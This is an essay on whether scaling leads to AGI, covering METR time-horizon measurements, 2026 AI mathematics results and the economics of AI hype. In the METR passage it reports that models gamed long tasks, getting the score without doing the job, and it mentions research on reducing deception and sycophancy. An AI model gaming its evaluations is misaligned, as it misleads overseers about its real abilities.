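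METR measures this with the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

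The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so each halving of task length multiplied the odds by about 1.8. If the curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

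Accumulating errors explain only part of the gap. If a model had a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's was less than a fifth. The rest comes from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Even if it had succeeded every time on the tasks with mixed results, it would have completed only two-thirds of the whole group, so to reach 80% it had to learn to do some of the tasks it always failed.

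| Model or period | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Best public models, February–March 2026 | about 12 h (5–61 h) | about 1.5 h (50 min–2 h 40 min) |
| Companies' internal models, same period | 16 h or more | 3–4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, as reported in September 2026 | about 12 h | 70 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, as reported in November 2026 | about a work week | – |

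The figures for early 2026 come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The two figures for Astra differ by more than a factor of three. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

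The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and also found almost the same long-run doubling time, about 196 days. The pace has since risen, and Faisal reports a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

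Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive than earlier progress.

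Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were already much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so November's figure is near the top of her range.

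This growth is the best reply to the reliability objection. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons rise at about the same rate, so the gap between them isn't closing, but reliability on a task of any given length keeps improving. Horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80% are three doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take about 11 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it four times out of five. That assumes the pace holds, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

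METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in that time. According to Metavert, reviewers in the Frontier Risk Report judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because models had found ways to get the score without doing the job.

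*Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. So the agents still failed, or needed help, on more than half of tasks that take an afternoon, whereas METR's tests indicated that agents had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about a week. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

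Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart are badly misleading. He calculates that, at 80% success, they imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also compares a projected 26.7 hours with an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133. But he derives the projections from general capability scores, so part of the excess comes from that conversion and not from METR's measurements. METR's own 80% figure for public models early in 2026, an hour and a half, is still more than seven times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That comparison is also inexact because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, so a task they could finish in 12 minutes might take one of METR's freelancers much longer.

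Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's time horizon as the length of job they can hand over to an AI. His data are weaker evidence that scaling has stalled, because the success rate of OpenAI's models on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

Amodei is still unsure about tasks whose results can't easily be checked, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a gap of this kind in new tests. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Scaling current methods has so far kept making models more reliable on verifiable tasks. For other work, developers first need a dependable way to grade the results, which more compute doesn't provide.

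### The AAAI survey

Critics of scaling often cite the AAAI survey of March 2025 as proof that most experts agree with them, and Voss was still citing it in October 2026. According to the accompanying report by 24 experienced researchers, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the researchers listed many of the same gaps: continual learning, long-term planning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

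*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. According to The Decoder, 53% were from North America. People at the labs that train the largest models were therefore probably a small minority. They know more about unpublished results than academics do, but they also have more to gain from optimism.

The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI. Nearly all the percentages in the ethics chapter are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 76% amounts to about 120 people who were interested enough in the subject to respond.

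The answers are also old for this field. When the respondents gave them, o3 had only just appeared and the best public models had time horizons of under two hours. "Current AI approaches" in early 2025 did not include most of the RL, memory and agent software that labs use now. A respondent who thought those approaches insufficient could see later developments as confirmation, because developers did add to them, or as refutation, because the additions were mostly more of what they already had. DeepMind's 2026 report is better evidence that the doubt persists, since its authors knew about the newer methods and work for a company that would profit if scaling were enough.

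## What results in mathematics and AI research show about scaling

DeepMind's 2026 report suggested that current systems recombine concepts people have already formed. Open problems in mathematics are a better test of this than ordinary work, much of which resembles something in the training data. Nobody has published the answers to these problems, and a computer can check a proposed proof.

Mathematicians first learned something interesting and new to them from an AI system in 2026. When OpenAI's o4-mini was new, Live Science quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that this had never happened.

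### The open problems solved in 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on roughly one in eleven. For 42% of the results, it also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

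The most famous result, which came on November 20, concerned the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16, and the hypothesis limits the error there to around 100 million. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved a weaker bound of about x^(7/8), which allows an error of 100 trillion at the same point.

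Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

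*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one lucky case is enough to settle a question.

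Lists of solved problems leave out the failures, so Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* fixed its list in advance. It tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This score is compatible with djbinder's count, because Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, and several of the labs' famous results came from unreleased models. But it means that anyone who gives a public model a hard open problem on a small budget should expect it to fail.

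### What was new in the proof of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both start with the same products, each using one number from every row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. For a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the products are 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10 and the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2.

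A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but a computer can find the determinant without calculating them all. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so the computer can turn everything below the diagonal into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), and 1 × −2 is −2. For 20 rows, this takes about 5,000 operations. The method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same subtraction changes it from 10 to −2.

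Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n*-row grid grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's model proved this by showing that, apart from a constant in the exponent, the permanent needs at least *n* to the power (log n)^(1/3) operations. Lance Fortnow explains the proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, (log n)^(1/3) is 2 when *n* is 256 and reaches 10 only when *n* has about 300 digits, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, far more than this lower bound.

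For about 25 years, the best-known approach had been geometric complexity theory, which uses advanced algebraic geometry. Neither company's proof uses this approach. Anthropic's proof adapts a tool that Volker Strassen developed to study matrix multiplication and uses it to divide the problem into two cases. One case needs an argument about rank, a standard measure of how much independent information a grid contains. The other uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor introduced in 1891. To show that any list of endless digit sequences is incomplete, Cantor built a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

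Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, finds the two companies' proofs similar, with both using a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites a New Scientist quote from Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Both descriptions can be right, because the parts of the proofs were old but nobody had made them work together on this problem.

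### Do the systems only recombine what they have seen?

If recombining means retrieving a stored solution and changing the details, these results refute the claim. In some cases the answer contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes about n^3 operations, and researchers have been looking for the lowest possible exponent since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many were extremely confident it was 2. In November, OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4. A system that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have answered 2.

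The claim is largely correct if recombining means joining known ideas in ways nobody had tried. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that he found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Similarly, Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

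The Riemann proof also began with Alpöge trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new. He guided the search to a suitable place to apply them, and in the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he credits Claude with much of what followed. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's argument for that version relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. To imitate multiplicity, Alpöge and Claude linked many theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

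People do mathematics in much the same way. Sauer calls it common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. The 2026 proofs also count as reasoning in Chollet's stricter sense of building a new procedure from existing pieces.

A stricter critic could say that the systems have not formed new concepts, which DeepMind's example of general relativity would require. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers, but a clever idea within a proof is less significant than a concept that reorganises a whole subject, as the idea of a group did for algebra in the nineteenth century. This criticism is harder to judge because mathematicians usually recognise such concepts only after years of using them, and they have barely started to read these proofs.

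The results also provide little evidence about scaling in the strict sense, because they came from long reasoning, training on problems with checkable answers and, in Alpöge's case, a skilled human partner. As with the ARC-AGI-2 scores, outsiders can't tell whether they also depended on a new principle.

### Why mathematics suits current training

Based on the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal, but it is narrower than general intelligence.

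A proof checker helps in two ways. During training, it can grade millions of attempts without a human reader, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable signal. When the model is working on an open problem, the checker makes failure cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. It could afford to fail ten times out of eleven because it could tell the successes from the failures.

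Checking proofs used to take a lot of human work because someone had to translate each ordinary proof into code. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI systems still made many errors in these translations in May 2026. In September, a large group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. AI systems can therefore increasingly check their own mathematics.

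Chollet similarly attributes the success of coding agents to clear rewards, such as whether code passes its tests, and to the models' ability to learn how a program behaves when it runs, Summify reports. He doesn't think their success necessarily shows higher fluid intelligence. His explanation is a good account of why training worked so well in coding and mathematics, but it doesn't establish that what the models learned falls short of intelligence. An open problem is new to both the developers and the model, which Chollet has always required of a fair test.

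### Tasks that need judgement

Mathematicians need judgement too, because they have to choose which approach to pursue before they know whether it will work. The models have evidently acquired some of this judgement. The best evidence on whether it carries over to other work is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise good research proposals.

The TASTE test asks models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, someone who guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model barely stood out from chance. Newer models did no better. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two models scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

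In the same month, three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They still had to verify and simplify the work. Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and the result contrasts sharply with *TASTE*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

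Suppose one in eleven of a system's proposals is good, about the same as OpenAI's success rate in mathematics. A perfect checker would pick out all the good ones. If a judge were right about 77% of proposals, a quarter of those it approved would be good. If it were right about 60%, only 13% would be. Generating more proposals would increase the number that either judge approved, but not the proportion that were good.

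*TASTE* is limited evidence because it is small, covers one field, and relies on experts' opinions, since nobody carried out both proposals in every pair to see which worked better. Models might improve quickly if developers could train them on thousands of research projects with known outcomes. But those outcomes take months or years to collect, so judgement about research is much harder to scale than skill at proving theorems. Until models judge research better, the mathematics results of 2026 are strong evidence that scaling the whole recipe can reach and pass expert level where answers can be checked, but weak evidence that it produces general intelligence.

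### Could scaled systems find the missing ideas?

Someone who accepts that AGI needs new ideas can still argue for scaling, on the grounds that AI systems will find those ideas themselves. The argument needs three premises:

1. Scaling current methods will produce systems that can do original AI research.
2. Those systems, or the people using them, can tell which of their ideas work.
3. Labs can pay for enough experiments to find the right ones.

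The mathematical results support the first premise, and so does *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). In this study at Anthropic, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The study is more relevant to the argument than any theorem because the agents were doing AI research. But people had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them, which is often the harder part of research.

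The second premise is stronger than the *TASTE* scores suggest, because a lab can train a model and measure the result instead of judging an idea by reading about it. It could measure pretraining loss, or use a test like ARC-AGI-3 to see whether a new method learns more efficiently. Continual learning would also be fairly easy to test, by checking what a system remembers after a month of work. Chollet reportedly thinks the core of AGI might fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code operating on a large store of knowledge. If he is right, the missing idea is short enough for an AI system to write down, and the hard part is recognising it.

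Recognising a valuable idea could be expensive. As Davidson pointed out, some methods help far more in a large training run than in a small one, so a small experiment can make a valuable idea look useless. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works at full size and a lab can afford to test 100 ideas at that size. If it picks them at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that works. Good judgement about which ideas to test would greatly improve those odds, but *TASTE* found such judgement lacking.

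Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, raises further doubts, mainly about the third premise. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version, each improvement leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large, so the whole series adds only 11% to 25% to the original gain. Naam also argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

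These objections are strongest against the prediction Naam targets, that AI will reach superintelligence within months. AI systems could find one or two missing ideas without a self-sustaining process if they were useful enough to do so before money ran short. His point that ideas get harder to find still applies to both predictions. So does his point about benchmarks, since OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on most research tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

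Naam published his essay on September 27, nine days before OpenAI's mathematics release. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. OpenAI's pretraining has since turned out to be improving much faster than before, although a backlog of human ideas may explain that. OpenAI's mathematics results are harder to reconcile with a general claim that hard problems slow AI down, because as recently as August Anthropic was reporting a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematical research doesn't need training runs, so it can progress much faster than AI research.

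### Would that count as scaling alone?

Suppose a future model invents the learning method that Chollet's company is looking for, and a system built with it becomes the first AGI. On the whole-recipe reading, scaling alone would not have been enough, even though a model invented the method, and Chollet could fairly say that his diagnosis was right.

The claim that "scaling leads to AGI" can mean that a scaled-up system would itself be AGI, or that scaled-up systems that are not AGI would do the research needed to reach it. In the second case, a company could reach AGI by spending all its money on larger versions of its existing systems, without employing anyone to look for a new paradigm. People who expect automated research to supply the missing ideas usually need only the second claim to be true.

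If AI researchers instead found hundreds of small improvements, with no single break from current methods, that would fit the incremental reading. A discovery like the Riemann proof, where a person chose the direction and the model supplied much of the rest, would be harder to classify. Deciding whether scaling had been enough would require a record of what the person and the model each contributed. Such records are rare even in mathematics, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its 372 results.

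## How generative AI can be both overhyped and transformative

"Overhyped yet transformative" summarises Chollet's view of generative AI's economic value but isn't his own phrase. In *Deep Learning with Python* he writes, "Don't believe the short-term hype, but do believe in the long-term vision." He gave the same advice in the first edition in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

### Hype as a gap with a date

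The claims that generative AI is overhyped and that it is transformative are easier to compare if hype means the gap between what people expect by a given date and what has happened by then. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, gives an example from his own career in speech technology. In the 1990s he and many others believed that natural conversation with computers was a few years away, and they kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting these expectations took nearly thirty more years and, according to Pieraccini, a completely different technology.

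A forecast about AI can fail even when AI has a large effect. Suppose someone predicts that within three years AI will make the economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. If growth would normally be 2% a year, it would have to rise to about 5.3%. If AI instead added half a percentage point, the economy would grow by 2.5% a year and the forecast would be wrong.

| Years | Output at 2% growth | Output at 2.5% growth | Gain from AI |
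|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 3 | 106.1 | 107.7 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 121.9 | 128.0 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 148.6 | 163.9 | 10.3% |

After three years, the gain is 1.5% instead of the forecast 10%. But after twenty years, the economy is about 10% larger. In an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one, that is worth about $3 trillion every year. Investors who borrowed because they believed the forecast may have gone bankrupt long before then.

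Whether something is overhyped also depends on who expected what. In early 2023 some commentators expected far too much when they predicted mass unemployment within a year. The forecasters Mowshowitz cites expected too little when they put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof a week after that forecast. Calling a technology overhyped before the predicted date arrives is itself a forecast and can be wrong.

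### Automation without general intelligence

Chollet thinks "cognitive automation" is a more accurate name for today's AI. He means that developers put human skills and knowledge into a form that computers can use. This works when a task has narrow requirements or plenty of precise examples. He compares such a system to a cartoon character, which can only act out the scenes someone drew for it and can't adapt to the unexpected as a living being can.

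Much paid work meets those conditions, so AI can have a large economic effect without being generally intelligent. In the closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that even with no technical progress for ten years, applying existing algorithms wherever they fit "would be a game changer for most industries". He expects full deployment to take "multiple decades".

The book gives practical reasons for the delay. Robust automation has to account for every possible situation, and training the model is often not the hard part. A company first has to decide what the system should predict, find a reliable measure of success and prepare the data. After launch, it has to monitor the results and build the next version. It has to repeat most of this work for each process it automates.

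But the book's first chapter also describes how companies can avoid much of this work by using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models can handle many tasks without special programming or retraining, so a company that can describe a task in a prompt may not need to collect any training data. It still has to check the results and change how its employees work, so deployment will lag behind the technology. But the lag may well be shorter for generative AI than for the custom-built systems the book mostly teaches people to make.

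Chollet's evidence of hype comes mainly from early 2023. He recalls pundits predicting mass unemployment and productivity gains of 10 to 100 times, neither of which had happened two years later. He puts annual investment in AI at over $100 billion and revenue at about $10 billion, although in the same chapter he says generative AI was earning tens of billions a year by mid-2025. He argued that investors were paying for what AI might soon do, much of which would "durably stay out of reach of existing technologies", and that the bubble would have to deflate somewhat.

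He compares this situation to the internet in 1998 and 1999, before a crash after which investment dried up for several years. AI's own precedents are less encouraging. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. When no such machine appeared, governments and researchers turned away from the field. Around 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, but these proved narrow and expensive to maintain.

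Chollet thinks the internet is the better comparison because deep learning already provides enormous business value and is a huge consumer success. He expects any new "AI winter" to be very mild. The distinction is reasonable, but it means his optimism depends on how people already use AI. That the internet was also overhyped doesn't support his optimism, because expert systems were overhyped too.

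He also argues that the hype helped create the technology. As early as 2013, some people in the technology industry feared that DeepMind was close to AGI. This fear led to the founding of OpenAI, which was then critical in starting the generative AI boom. According to Chollet, OpenAI told recruits in 2016 that it would achieve AGI by 2020. That forecast was badly wrong, but if his account is right, it helped produce a valuable industry.

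### The 2023 thread and Marcus's "dud"

Chollet set out his economic view in a Twitter thread in January 2023. He compared the mood in AI to the 2021 enthusiasm for web3, a set of internet services based on blockchains. People around him assumed that AI would change civilisation within two or three years and return a hundred times their investment. Futurism quotes his complaint that investors relied on "data-free narratives rather than actual revenue data".

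In Chollet's optimistic case, generative AI would become a common way to use most technology products and to find information. In his pessimistic case, language models would succeed only in niches such as marketing copy, and image generation would peak around 2024 as a business worth billions of dollars a year. He expected an outcome between the two, somewhat closer to the pessimistic case, although he also thought the models would improve tremendously.

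That August, Gary Marcus was gloomier. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he pointed out that company valuations assumed trillion-dollar markets, while revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He allowed that revenue could grow a thousandfold, but thought it might never do so. Less than two weeks later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, he cited an S&P Global survey in which 28% of respondents had an AI project running across their company and 31% were still at the pilot stage.

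Those survey figures fit both men's views, because few companies would have got beyond pilots in the first year whether generative AI was a dud or was useful but slow to deploy. The later growth in revenue fits Chollet's view much better. Revenue rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions by mid-2025, which is very roughly a hundredfold increase in two years. Few people would call a product with such sales a dud, although revenue isn't profit and this was still far short of a trillion-dollar market.

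### How Chollet's predictions have turned out

The 2017 edition of Chollet's textbook contained a long list of predictions, which he quotes in full in the 2025 edition. He concludes that most of them have "either come true or are on the verge of coming true". The table adds some predictions that he doesn't review there.

| Year | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI will be an assistant, answer questions and help teach children | Came true |
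| 2017 | AI will drive people around and deliver their groceries | Partly true: driverless cars serve several American cities |
| 2017 | AI will help scientists make discoveries, including in mathematics | Came true |
| 2017 | Convincing dialogue systems will remain out of reach for a long time | Wrong: ChatGPT appeared in 2022 |
| 2023 | The outcome will be closer to the pessimistic case | Wrong: it was closer to the optimistic case |
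| 2023 | The hopes of civilisation-altering impact in two to three years are unfounded | Right about the economy |
| 2023 | AGI is a "pipe dream" | Unresolved, but Chollet no longer thinks so |
| 2025 | The AI bubble will lose some air | Not yet: the investment boom continued |

Chollet judges his own forecasts a little generously. His 2025 review gives good evidence for those about assistants, homework help and driverless cars, but omits groceries and his pessimistic forecast about dialogue systems, which was the most relevant to generative AI. He also wrote in 2025 that AI was already the main way many people found information, which supports the verdict on the 2023 thread.

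The prediction about mathematics was probably the boldest, and it has held up best. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge describing what he saw as "one dawn across science of something far greater". She also mentions OpenAI's September announcement that a model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That announcement set off a controversy about credit. The 2025 textbook was cautious by comparison, citing mathematician Terence Tao's belief that AI could become a reliable co-author in research by around 2026.

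Chollet made the "pipe dream" remark in passing, to point out that his optimistic case had nothing to do with AGI. That point was sound, but he later revised the forecast. Two years after the remark, he had started a company to build AGI and expected it by about 2030. Yet the textbook published that same year says human-level AI is so far off that "we have no way to predict how long it will take". Part of that chapter may predate his revised forecast.

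Chollet has repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would become capable, and most of his mistakes are of this kind. His doubts about sudden economic change have been justified so far. His economic argument can still be right despite those mistakes, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. But given this record, his claims about what existing technology will never do deserve less trust than his claims about how slowly companies change.

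### Is the claim too vague to fail?

Somebody always expects too much of a new technology, so "overhyped" is easy to defend. Refuting the least careful promises of 2023 gives little evidence about whether more careful forecasters were wrong. "Transformative in the long term" is even easier to defend, because it sets no deadline. Chollet's claim about deploying existing algorithms also can't be tested directly, because it assumes a decade without technical progress and progress continued.

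Numbers and dates would make it possible to test the claim that generative AI is both overhyped and transformative. "Overhyped" could mean that AI will have raised output by less than 10% by 2028, and "transformative" that it will have raised output by at least 10% by 2045. Both predictions could plausibly fail, the first because of a sudden boom and the second because of two disappointing decades. Chollet hasn't given any such figures, but they are in the spirit of what he says.

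Even with numbers, getting an answer from national statistics alone would take a long time. Suppose growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The uncertainty in the average over *n* independent years is then 1.5/√n, which takes 36 years to fall to a quarter of a point. Half a point of extra growth would be twice that uncertainty, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. A change worth trillions of dollars could therefore go undetected in total output for a generation. Evidence from particular companies, occupations and tasks can give an answer much sooner.

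### Does the internet comparison hold?

Investors can lose a fortune on a technology that goes on to change the economy, as they did with the internet. The Nasdaq share index fell by about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its old peak until 2015. By then people were using the internet for shopping, banking, work and much of their social lives.

Computing's effect on economic growth was less impressive. Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers had then been around for 40 years. Productivity gains came in the 1990s after the internet arrived, but Quiggin stresses that they were short-lived. Even a short boost can matter a great deal. An extra percentage point of growth for ten years enlarges an economy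 about as much as an extra half a point for twenty, and the economy keeps the gain after growth returns to normal.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that AI keeps gaining new abilities. The internet became faster and reached more people, but it remained a way of moving data. A company that installed an AI system to answer customers in 2024 could have used a 2026 model to write much of its software as well. If companies take ten years to adopt a new ability, the economy of 2036 will mainly reflect what models could do in 2026. Rapid progress would then make the eventual effect larger without bringing it much sooner.

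Rapid progress could also shorten the delay, because AI can do some of the work of deploying AI. Coding agents can connect a model to a company's old databases, for example, whereas in the 1990s programmers had to build every online shop by hand. But a company might put off a big project because next year's model will be cheaper and easier to use. Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry.

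Quiggin compares today's data centres to the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which companies also built ahead of demand. Much of that fibre stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. But AI chips go out of date within several years, so apart from the buildings and power connections, an AI crash would leave less for later users to buy cheaply.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, despite their transformative effects. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends this approach, but only as long as there is no break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research itself. Chollet's comparison with the internet needs the same exception.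 Even after such a break, Narayanan argues, no single achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Bottlenecks outside the technology

Chollet attributes the delay partly to the limits of present systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

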